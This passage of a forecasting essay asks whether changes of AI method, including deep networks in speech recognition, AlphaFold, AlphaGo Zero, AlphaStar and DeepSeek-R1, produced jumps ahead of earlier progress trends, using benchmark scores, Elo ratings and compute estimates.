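The 2017 translation results suggest that the actual jump was smaller, since the base transformer used only about six times less training compute than the best earlier single model for English-to-German translation. Its rivals were much stronger than a plain single-layer LSTM, because researchers had spent years improving recurrent systems with attention, more layers and mixtures of experts. Whether a record jumps depends on the gain over the best existing system, which will usually be smaller than the gain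 over a simple version of the old method.

A compute-equivalent gain also omits one of the transformer's main effects: parallel training let developers train a single model on far more hardware. Ho and colleagues say their estimate may be too low because some of the progress they attribute to compute might not have been practical with recurrent networks. This effect also arrived over several years, as companies bought the hardware.

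How long such gains continue depends on whether compute keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further has no effect until T also rises. The paper does not claim that AI development works this way, but a milder version would apply to any method whose advantage depends on scale.

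A growing advantage also affects how much warning a change of method gives. Josephson argues that the most valuable inventions can look unpromising in small experiments, so only organisations with a lot of compute are likely to recognise them. The researcher Tom Davidson has replied that developers can run experiments at several small scales and extrapolate. The LSTM and transformer curves support Davidson on one point, because the difference in slope is visible in networks of under 30 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards. A similar test in 2017 could have shown that the transformer's lead was widening, but not how large it would become, because the extrapolation is too sensitive.

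## Less cited switches, including ones that failed

AlexNet, DQN and the transformer are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often a new method brings a jump. If researchers proposed ten replacements for a standard method and two produced jumps, a list compiled years later would probably include those two and few of the other eight. *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short blog post from Entropic Thoughts, is an example of this survivorship bias. It plots progress in object detection, speech recognition and image recognition, three fields where deep learning succeeded, though it also notes that new techniques rarely take over so quickly.

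A fairer sample would include successes that people seldom cite and proposed replacements that never took over. Speech recognition and protein structure prediction are useful successes because both fields had public tests for more than a decade before deep learning arrived, whereas ImageNet had held only two contests before AlexNet.

### Deep networks in speech recognition

Until about 2010, most speech recognisers combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model handled timing by treating speech as a sequence of short states of varying length. A Gaussian mixture model scored how well a brief slice of sound fitted each state, using a blend of bell-shaped curves to describe that state's sounds. Deep networks replaced only the Gaussian mixture model.

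The new method also depended on the old one. Researchers trained a network on slices of sound labelled by state, and they got the labels by running a Gaussian-mixture system over recordings with known transcripts. In 2015, IBM's speech team still counted a strong Gaussian-mixture system among the ingredients of a good recogniser.

The first successes came in 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by four research groups, compares the error rates of many systems at recognising individual speech sounds. The best older system listed had an error rate of 24.4%, and deep networks reduced it to 22.4% and later to 20.5%. But at about the time of the first deep-network record, another team reached 21.7% with Gaussian mixtures by borrowing techniques from larger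 speech tasks, so part of the gain had been available to the old method, as with the linear learner on Atari games.

The best-known result came two years later on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reduced it by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%, by replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network.

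However, the 27.4% came from a simplified Gaussian-mixture system that processed each recording once and didn't adapt to the speaker. According to Hinton and colleagues, a full Gaussian-mixture system with several passes, speaker adaptation and 2,000 hours of training speech scored 18.6% on the same test. The deep network matched that with only 309 hours. The change of method therefore saved a lot of training data and engineering but hardly improved the best score.

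The advantage may also have grown with scale, as the transformer's did. Earlier networks of this type, trained on tens of hours of speech, cut errors by 16%, about half the reduction that Seide and colleagues achieved with more than 300 hours. The earlier work used different recordings and simpler networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of data alone.

### The speech record over twenty years

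Saon, Kuo and colleagues reviewed two decades of Switchboard results in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). The table adds the record from IBM's next system, described in *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016).

| Year | System | Method for judging sounds | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A leading recogniser | Older statistical methods | 43% |
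| 2000 | Cambridge University | Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | Gaussian mixtures | 15.2% |
| 2011–2014 | Several groups, simpler systems | Deep networks | 12–14% |
| 2015 | IBM | Deep networks | 8.0% |
| 2016 | IBM | Deep networks | 6.6% |

The error rate fell by about 15% a year in relative terms from 1995 to 2000, then by about 6% a year until 2004. If it had kept falling at the slower pace, the error rate would have reached 7.9% in 2015, almost exactly IBM's actual result. By this measure, deep networks only kept speech recognition on its earlier trend. The 1995 and 2004 scores come from different test sets, though, so the match is partly luck.

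The series also has no Gaussian-mixture result after 2004. Saon and colleagues describe that year's system as the peak of the method's development, so progress may have stalled until deep networks restarted it. If so, the switch caused a slope change that a trend line from 2004 to 2015 doesn't show. The further 17.5% fall in the error rate between 2015 and 2016 supports this.

Only part of the later improvement came from the networks that judge sounds. IBM's error rate fell 2.4 points from its previous best of 10.4% by 2015, and better language models accounted for 1.3 of those points. The new system also trained on about 2,000 hours of speech, while the previous one had used only the roughly 300 hours of Switchboard recordings.

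In 2015, Saon and colleagues at IBM extrapolated past trends and expected computers to match human accuracy at speech recognition within a decade. Less than two years later, another IBM paper, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), disputed a claim that a rival system had already done so. It reported a new record but noted that many speakers in the test recordings also appeared in the training data, which made all the systems look better than they were. The reference transcripts also contained mistakes. Faria, Janin and colleagues corrected them and changed the scoring rules in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). This lowered the record for a research system to 2.3%, a level at which flaws in a benchmark can affect results as much as a year of progress does.

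### Protein structure before AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested prediction programs on proteins whose structures laboratories have determined, or soon will, but have not published. Its main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted backbone matches the real one. A random model scores between 20 and 30, a model with the right overall fold scores about 50 or more, and a model about as accurate as laboratory measurements scores above 90.

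The hardest category, free modelling, contains proteins that don't resemble any known structure. Programs made little progress on them for about ten years, then began to improve after researchers learned to extract more information from evolution. When one amino acid mutates, another that touches it in the folded protein often mutates to compensate. So if two positions in a family of related proteins tend to change together, they are probably in contact.

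Amino acids that change together across related proteins often touch, but indirect links long made it hard to predict contacts this way. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also change together without touching. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that the precision of contact predictions stayed at or slightly above 20% for many years. Statistical methods that consider all the pairs together then raised the best group's precision to 27% in 2014 and 47% in 2016. Deep learning raised it to 70% in 2018.

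By the years-ahead formula, the 2016 gain, which came from a statistical advance that few people outside the field have heard of, was further ahead of trend than the 2018 gain from deep learning. Precision had risen by at most seven points between 2012 and 2014, so the 20-point gain in 2016 was nearly four years ahead of trend, or more. The 23-point gain in 2018 was only about four months ahead, because the statistical methods had already set a pace of ten points a year.

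### AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold. Earlier programs predicted which amino acids touched and passed the list to a complicated folding program. AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict a range of likely distances between every pair of amino acids. It converted these predictions into an energy function, then adjusted the protein's shape to minimise the energy. The energy is low when the distances in the shape match the predictions.

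On free-modelling targets, the average score of the best models rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. In a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed with his own program, found that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 rounds' worth of progress in one two-year round, judged by the pace from 2012 to 2016. That put it about 1.6 years ahead of trend. The runner-up improved by almost exactly one round's worth.

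AlQuraishi also points out that the advance in 2016 was about as large in absolute terms but produced few if any headlines. He attributes part of the difference in coverage to DeepMind's publicity. A list of famous cases therefore gives a distorted picture of the successes as well as leaving out failures.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, an entirely new system, in the 2020 CASP assessment. The first AlphaFold had used a statistical summary of related proteins, but AlphaFold 2 took the related sequences themselves as input and used attention to weight them by relevance. DeepMind also trained the whole system to produce the final structure, whereas it had trained the first AlphaFold's network only to predict distances. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports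 that another group scored higher on only four targets.

How far ahead of trend this was depends on which results make up the trend.

| Prior trend | Points per year | AlphaFold 2's score | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets, 2016–2018 | 6.4 | About 85 | About 2 |
| Hard targets, 2012–2016 | About 3.6 | About 85 | About 5 |
| All targets, 1994–2016 | 0.6 | 92.4 | About 50 |

The first row treats the first AlphaFold as part of the trend. Scores on the hardest targets rose from a little over 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020, or nearly four years of progress in two. That four-year figure agrees with AlQuraishi's 2018 estimate that the average would reach about 85 in four years if the new pace continued. The second row uses the pace before AlphaFold, estimated by dividing the 12.8-point gain of 2018 by AlQuraishi's 1.8. The estimate is rough because the 12.8 points describe the best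 models from all groups.

Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* supplies the historical figures in the last row. It gives a winning median of 47 in 1994 and around 60 in 2002, followed by stagnation until 2018. At the average rate since 1994, AlphaFold 2 came half a century early. A trend starting in 2002 would show no yearly gain, so the same calculation would be impossible. The apparent stagnation is misleading, though, because CASP found that even on proteins with known relatives, predictions improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the ten years before. Overall medians also depend on the mix of easy and hard targets in each round.

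Five years is the most reasonable of the three estimates for the full effect of the switch, though one informed forecast suggests a somewhat larger lead. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalls that after the 2018 contest he had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s. He writes that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

AlQuraishi compares AlexNet's breakthrough to a 2016 paper by Jinbo Xu's group, which first showed that deep learning could make a real difference to protein prediction. The big improvement came four years later, from a much more developed system, so anyone who measured only deep learning's first success would have missed it. Contact precision, which had been informative in 2016 and 2018, hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, so it didn't reflect the improvement either.

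Other groups also improved quickly. By 2020 several had passed the first AlphaFold's level, and fully automatic servers were roughly as good as the best entries of 2018. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved little in 2020. In 2022, after researchers extended the new single-protein methods to this problem, accuracy at the points where proteins meet almost doubled.

### Replacements that did not replace anything

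The same two fields produced several ideas that researchers promoted as the way forward and that then failed or became part of something else.

**Early neural networks for speech.** Around 1990, researchers tried networks with one hidden layer in place of Gaussian mixtures. The gain was too small to displace the established method, and for years the networks mostly supplied extra inputs to Gaussian-mixture systems. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) attributes this to limited computing power and training data. The switch would have looked like a failure in 2000, but it had succeeded by 2015.

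**Layer-by-layer pretraining.** In the first deep speech networks, each layer was initially trained without labels to model the patterns in its input. This seemed essential to training deep networks, and it always helped on TIMIT. On Switchboard, which had far more labelled speech, it reduced the word error rate by less than one percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. Hinton and colleagues, some of whom had developed the technique, concluded that it was "not critical" there. IBM's 2015 system still built up its networks layer by layer, but with labelled data.

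**Physics-based refinement.** In 2008, CASP added a contest for refining rough protein models, on the assumption that only simulating the forces between atoms could make them accurate in detail. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in 2020 only four methods improved their starting models on average, and none of their results came close to AlphaFold 2's direct predictions. They conclude that the assumption was probably wrong. Progress also appeared to stall partly because ordinary prediction programs had adopted refinement steps, which left fewer errors for specialists to correct.

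**End-to-end folding.** AlQuraishi's program, RGN, replaced the usual chain of separate steps with one network trained to output a finished structure. A similar system called NEMO appeared at about the same time. Neither could compete with the leading programs in 2018, partly because they used much less evolutionary information. The approach later succeeded as part of AlphaFold 2, which combined end-to-end training with the full set of related sequences.

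Machine learning has better-known examples of the same outcomes. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton's group presented capsule networks as an improvement on convolutional networks. They did well on handwritten digits but never displaced convolutional networks on large photographs. The same year, OpenAI promoted evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights, as an alternative to standard reinforcement learning. They were easy to run on many processors at once but generally needed more practice data, and the standard methods remained dominant. State-space models such as Mamba, from 2023, process text with an updated form of recurrence. Several later language models combine them with attention instead of dropping attention.

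### Which changes of method produced jumps

| Change of method | Jump | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Several years | Faster |
| DQN, 2013 | Too little history to measure | No earlier rate to compare |
| Transformer, 2017 | Probably a few months in translation | Possibly faster in language modelling |
| Deep networks in speech, 2009–2012 | None visible in the best scores | Probably faster |
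| Statistical contact prediction, 2014–2016 | About four years | Still fast in 2018, then flat |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | About 1.6 years | Faster |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Two to five years on hard targets | Close to the maximum score |
| Pretraining, refinement and early end-to-end folding | None of their own | No lasting change of their own |

Jumps look less typical in the wider sample than the famous cases suggest, even among methods that won. The sample is still biased, because it includes only failures mentioned in accounts of successful fields. Many others must have gone unrecorded, so counting the rows would not give a rate.

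New data explains fewer of the jumps than AlexNet would suggest. Before 2018, protein prediction had no new data source comparable to ImageNet. AlQuraishi notes that the rate at which new structures appeared was not increasing, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that large new collections of genetic sequences had only a modest effect that year. Abriata and Dal Peraro confirm in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13* that the targets in 2016 and 2018 had not become easier either.

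In 2018, 98 groups entered CASP, and some had worked on protein structure prediction for decades, so a lack of earlier effort doesn't explain the protein results either, though it may explain much of DQN's lead on a new benchmark. DeepMind added a large team with the computing power to test many ideas quickly. AlQuraishi guesses that about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from a few simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering of the network.

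The most common factor is computing power that a field had not yet used. AlexNet's graphics cards are the clearest case. Deep speech networks also depended on faster hardware, but at first they only matched the best existing system, which had years of refinements and more than six times as much training data. New computing power seems most likely to produce a visible jump when the established method has stopped improving or cannot make good use of it.

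## Human examples against self-play in Go and StarCraft

DeepMind's Go programs are a closer precedent for the switch that Silver and Sutton propose than AlexNet, DQN or the transformer, because DeepMind trained versions of the same system with and without human games. Its StarCraft program was a second test and had the opposite result.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Nothing is hidden and there is no luck. The game is hard for computers because it has far too many possible continuations to check, and because it is difficult to tell who is ahead in an unfinished position.

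### AlphaGo's training

The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006. The program simulates many continuations from the current position, records how well each move does, and runs more of its later simulations on the moves that have done well. To judge a position, it plays rollouts, which are fast, partly random games from that position to the end, and counts the wins.

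AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. As Silver (2016) describes, a policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It trained on 30 million positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A smaller, faster version learned to choose moves for the rollouts. The policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves that led to wins more likely. A value network learned from these games to predict the winner from a position. During a match, AlphaGo used the policy network to suggest moves to search, and the value network and rollouts to evaluate the resulting positions.

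In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, and learned entirely by playing against itself. One network did both jobs:

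(p, v) = f(s; θ),

where s is the position, θ stands for the network's weights, p gives a probability for each possible move, and v predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a new set of probabilities, π. The program chose its move using π and played on until the game had a winner, recorded as z. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

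loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second, summed over all possible moves, penalises differences between the network's probabilities and those from the search. The third keeps the weights small.

If the network gives a move a probability of 30% but the search uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on that move, the target becomes 75%, and training raises the probability the network gives it. If the network predicted v = 0.2 and the player won, the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the prediction for similar positions. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better targets.

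AlphaGo Zero also learned by copying moves, but the moves came from its own search. That search improved along with the network, whereas the planner that Guo and colleagues' Atari network copied stayed the same throughout.

### What the ratings mean

Researchers compare Go programs with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is rated D points higher, the expected share of games that player wins is

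E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The table gives DeepMind's Elo ratings for four versions of AlphaGo. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 76% of their games, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to win about 91%. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Version | Human games in training? | Hardware during matches | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | Yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
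| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (December 2016) | Yes, at the start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days (2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.8175)), or about 87%, and Zero won 89 games in a 100-game match. Its lead over AlphaGo Lee is 1,446 points, which implies about one loss in 4,000 games. A version of Zero trained for three days had already beaten AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none.

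An Elo rating reduces strength to a single number, which hides particular weaknesses. One such weakness is in reading ladders, zigzag chases across the board in which a player may need to look dozens of moves ahead to know whether the stones can escape. The original AlphaGo received hand-designed information about ladders, as *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) notes, and Zero did not. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of the self-play method, reports that its program learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. In 2023 other researchers found strategies that beat KataGo, a top program trained by self-play, far more often than its rating would suggest.

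### The cost of self-play

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a blog summary of DeepMind's paper of the same name, points out that AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. It says AlphaGo Zero played better with a thirtieth of the training time and a twelfth of the computing power. But the second figure compares only the TPUs used to play matches, 4 for AlphaGo Zero and 48 for AlphaGo Lee, and leaves out the computing used to generate millions of practice games.

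AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three-day run, about 19 every second. If an average game lasts 200 moves, that is nearly a billion positions, over 30 times as many as in AlphaGo's dataset of human games. Choosing the moves would have taken about 1.6 trillion simulations. The 40-day run took 29 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day almost 8,000 years.

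DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human examples but used a great deal of compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly 13,000 times as much as the big transformer used in the same year, and about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3 three years later.

### The direct comparison

DeepMind also trained a network with Zero's design to predict the moves in human games, and combined it with the same kind of search. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but played worse. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022), the self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours and finished about 500 Elo points ahead. With that lead, the self-play version would win about 95% of games.

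This is good evidence that copying professionals and playing well are different goals. A network that copies people learns their mistakes along with their good moves, and professionals rarely played some of Zero's best moves. The result also fits the computer scientist Satinder Singh's comment, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that programs based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

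However, the comparison favoured self-play in the amount of data, since the self-play network could generate as many new positions as it needed. It also didn't include the most relevant alternative, a network that learned from human games and then improved through self-play. The experiment therefore shows that experience alone beat imitation alone, but not that human examples are useless, let alone harmful, to a program that will also learn from experience.

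AlphaGo Master partly fills that gap. Manning's *AlphaGo Zero*, a textbook chapter, explains that Master started from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. It used essentially the same network design and training method as Zero, but kept some hand-designed features and rollouts. Master reached an Elo rating of 4,858, and Zero needed about 21 days of self-play to match it.

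Of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and the final version of Zero, 1,119, or more than three quarters, separate Lee from Master, which still started from human games. The other 327 points separate Master from Zero, but they don't isolate the effect of dropping human data, because Zero also dropped the hand-designed features and the rollouts, and the two programs may have had different amounts of training.

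### A better network

Much of the gain from Lee to Master probably came from a better network design. AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks, each a plain stack of convolutional layers. The design Master shared with Zero combined them into one network with two outputs and added residual connections, which let information skip past layers and make very deep networks easier to train.

DeepMind tested these two changes separately, training each network on the same set of games. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) reports a gain of about 600 Elo points from combining the networks and another 600 from residual connections. The total, about 1,200, is slightly more than Master's lead over Lee. The gains might not add up in a full system, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they removed parts of the transformer one at a time. Even so, changes unrelated to human data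 could account for most of the rise.

A rough calculation from other results supports this. AlphaZero, a more general successor, had an estimated rating of 4,430 and beat the three-day version of Zero by 60 games to 40. A 60% score corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, which puts three-day Zero near 4,360 and the human-trained network, which was 500 points weaker, near 3,860. The human-trained network was therefore at least as strong as AlphaGo Lee, even though it had learned only by imitation and AlphaGo Lee had trained for months, partly by self-play. Its newer network made up for the lack of self-play. However, these ratings are pieced together from different matches and could easily be off by a hundred points or more.

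*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economist's analysis of game-playing programs, also attributes much of Zero's gain to a larger network. DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list the simpler inputs, the single network and the absence of rollouts as helpful, but instead credit the "algorithmic change" with making the system much more powerful, because human knowledge no longer limited it. The training loop may well be responsible. But Master used much the same loop after starting from human games, so its strength is evidence for learning from search, and little evidence about whether to discard human games.

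The timing supports the same conclusion. The table gives the date of each version's first public or official match, except for Zero, where it gives the publication date.

| Step | Elo gain | Months | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan to Lee | 595 | 5 | 119 |
| Lee to Master | 1,119 | 9.5 | 118 |
| Master to Zero | 327 | 9.5 | 34 |

At the earlier pace, Zero's 327-point gain would have taken a little under three months. DeepMind submitted its first findings to a journal in April 2017, less than four months after Master appeared, so the interval may have been much shorter than the table suggests. Even measured to that date, Zero's gain was about on trend, so dropping human games did not produce a jump over DeepMind's recent progress. However, improvement may get harder as programs approach perfect play.

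### AlphaGo against earlier programs

AlphaGo's first appearance was more abrupt than AlphaGo Zero's. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, the first Go program dates to 1968, but ratings from before programs began playing on the KGS internet server are unreliable because programs rarely entered human tournaments. Monte Carlo tree search made programs much stronger after 2006. According to *Learning to Play*, they then stagnated for years around the level of a strong amateur, and experts in computer games expected them to take at least another ten years to reach the top.

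Results from handicap games are similar. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones, and needing fewer of them means the players are closer in strength. In 2012 Zen, one of the best programs, beat a top-ranked professional with a four-stone handicap. In March 2016 it beat another with three. At that rate of one stone every four years, a program would have won without a handicap in about 2028, 12 years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. This trend rests on only two games against different opponents, and the second took place a week after the Lee Sedol match.

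Longer records suggest that AlphaGo's lead was smaller. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before that match, describes how Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of Go programs in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years. By that estimate, AlphaGo was a year late. Progress slowed after the forecast, so the same method would probably have given a later date in 2014. Progress sped up again just before AlphaGo, when other teams also added neural networks. Facebook's darkforest, with only one or two people working on it, gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached an even higher rank in January 2016.

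Most of these comparisons ignore hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that the programs in a 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. Brundage found that the smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was rated around 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone, a leading older program that used somewhat fewer ordinary processors and no graphics processors. The largest version, with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors, was rated well over 3,000.

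DeepMind's ratings put Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, a difference of about 1,240 points. If the small version of AlphaGo was about 300 points better than Crazy Stone on roughly similar hardware, the method accounts for about a quarter of the difference and the extra hardware for the rest. This probably understates the method's share, because AlphaGo had only two seconds per move in the hardware test. Nobody ran Crazy Stone on hundreds of processors, so we don't know how much of the extra hardware an older program could have used.

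Hardware continued to matter for programs trained by self-play. In the *ELF OpenGo* experiments, doubling the number of simulations per move added about 200 Elo points even to the final version. Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage had extended the relationship between hardware and rating to longer thinking times, and found that more computing per move might bring AlphaGo close to Lee's level without any new ideas.

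He concludes that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but that it's unclear whether it departed from a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than any earlier Go team. AI Impacts later listed a hardware-adjusted study of Go as particularly important research to do. Nuño Sempere's notes, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, quote that request but measure ships and journeys around the world, so they contain no estimate for Go.

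### Chess

Chess shows that the first results of a new method can look poor. *performance trends in ai* (2017) describes Giraffe, a 2015 deep-learning chess program rated 2,412, about the level of the leading programs of the late 1990s. Chess programs had been gaining about fifty Elo points a year for four decades, according to AI Impacts, so Giraffe was far behind the best programs of its time. In December 2017 AlphaZero applied the self-play loop to chess and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

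Conventional chess programs then caught up by borrowing from the new approach. They search far more positions than AlphaZero does, but they used to evaluate them with hand-written rules. Klein reports that by 2022 the strongest program was a version of Stockfish that kept the conventional search but evaluated positions with a small neural network. It ran on a home computer and could beat Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero.

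### StarCraft, where human games were essential

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Most of the map is hidden, and each player makes thousands of decisions per game. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster league in 2019 and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games. DeepMind's 2019 paper on the program reports that imitation alone was enough to beat about 84% of ranked players. AlphaStar then improved through reinforcement learning, playing against a large league of other versions of itself, some of which specialised in finding weaknesses. Human data also guided this stage, since the training penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation and rewarded it for following human players' opening plans.

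The researchers also trained smaller versions with parts of the system removed. The version without human data was far weaker, and they judged the data critical to good performance. A program that starts with random actions in StarCraft will almost never build up an economy and an army, let alone discover a good strategy whose benefits take ten minutes to appear. DQN had failed at Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason.

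StarCraft strategies tend to beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A program that trains only against its latest version can learn to beat that version and lose the ability to beat older ones. Training on human games gives the program a variety of strategies from the start.

One experiment with smaller systems doesn't prove that larger ones would also need human data to play StarCraft well. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned by self-play without human games. But its designers rewarded it for intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold and destroying buildings, and they used human knowledge of the game to choose those rewards.

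### Why self-play suited Go

Go's rules are short and exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. This let programs search ahead during training and find better moves for the network to copy. Without an accurate simulator, a program can search only through its own predictions, and may learn to exploit their errors.

Simulating a game of Go also takes little computation beyond running the network, which is why AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days. Experiments in the physical world take longer, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge.

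The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, so AlphaGo Zero needed neither human raters nor intermediate rewards. Even two players making random moves eventually finish a game, and one of them wins. The untrained network could therefore learn from its first games, unlike an untrained agent in StarCraft. Self-play also kept the difficulty at the right level, since the opponent improved at the same rate as the learner.

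However, people supplied more than the rules. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested that AlphaGo's design might contain its programmers' implicit knowledge of how to build systems for problems like Go. Tree search is the clearest example, because researchers had spent a decade adapting it to the game.

Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, and the first they named was protein folding. But the AlphaFold system that DeepMind entered in the CASP contest a year later had learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined. It had no fast and exact simulator of folding to train on.

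## Reasoning models as a partial switch to experience

Self-play suited Go partly because the rules determine who has won. Most uses of language have no such rule, but a maths problem with a known answer or a program with a set of tests can be checked in a similar way. Developers now use such problems to train reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full o1 that December.

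### Rewarding answers that can be checked

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method step by step in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Its simplest experiment, R1-Zero, started from V3-Base, a model pretrained to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, and went straight to reinforcement learning.

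For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. A simple program then scores them by comparing the final result with the known answer or by running the model's code on test cases. A smaller check rewards the model for marking where its reasoning begins and ends. The training procedure compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

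Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Other terms in the formula keep each update small.

Suppose only correctness counts, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

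The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. V3-Base solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for American high-school students. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a particular problem has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in its 16 attempts. A network with random weights would produce gibberish and almost never earn a reward, much as DQN almost never scored in Montezuma's Revenge. R1-Zero got its starting ability from pretraining on human text, as AlphaStar did from recordings of human games.

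### What still comes from people

The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, but R1-Zero began with a model already trained on trillions of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Pretraining used about 82% of that. Reasoning training used about 15%, which was still roughly twice the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero.

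People also supplied the problems and the correct answers. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the measured results of long-running activity in the world, whereas R1-Zero learned from separate exercises with an answer key.

DeepSeek-R1 relied on imitation more than R1-Zero did. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at general writing. DeepSeek therefore first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the company then applied reinforcement learning, trained R1 to imitate about 800,000 samples, and applied reinforcement learning again. The samples combined the best of the model's own answers with material on other subjects.

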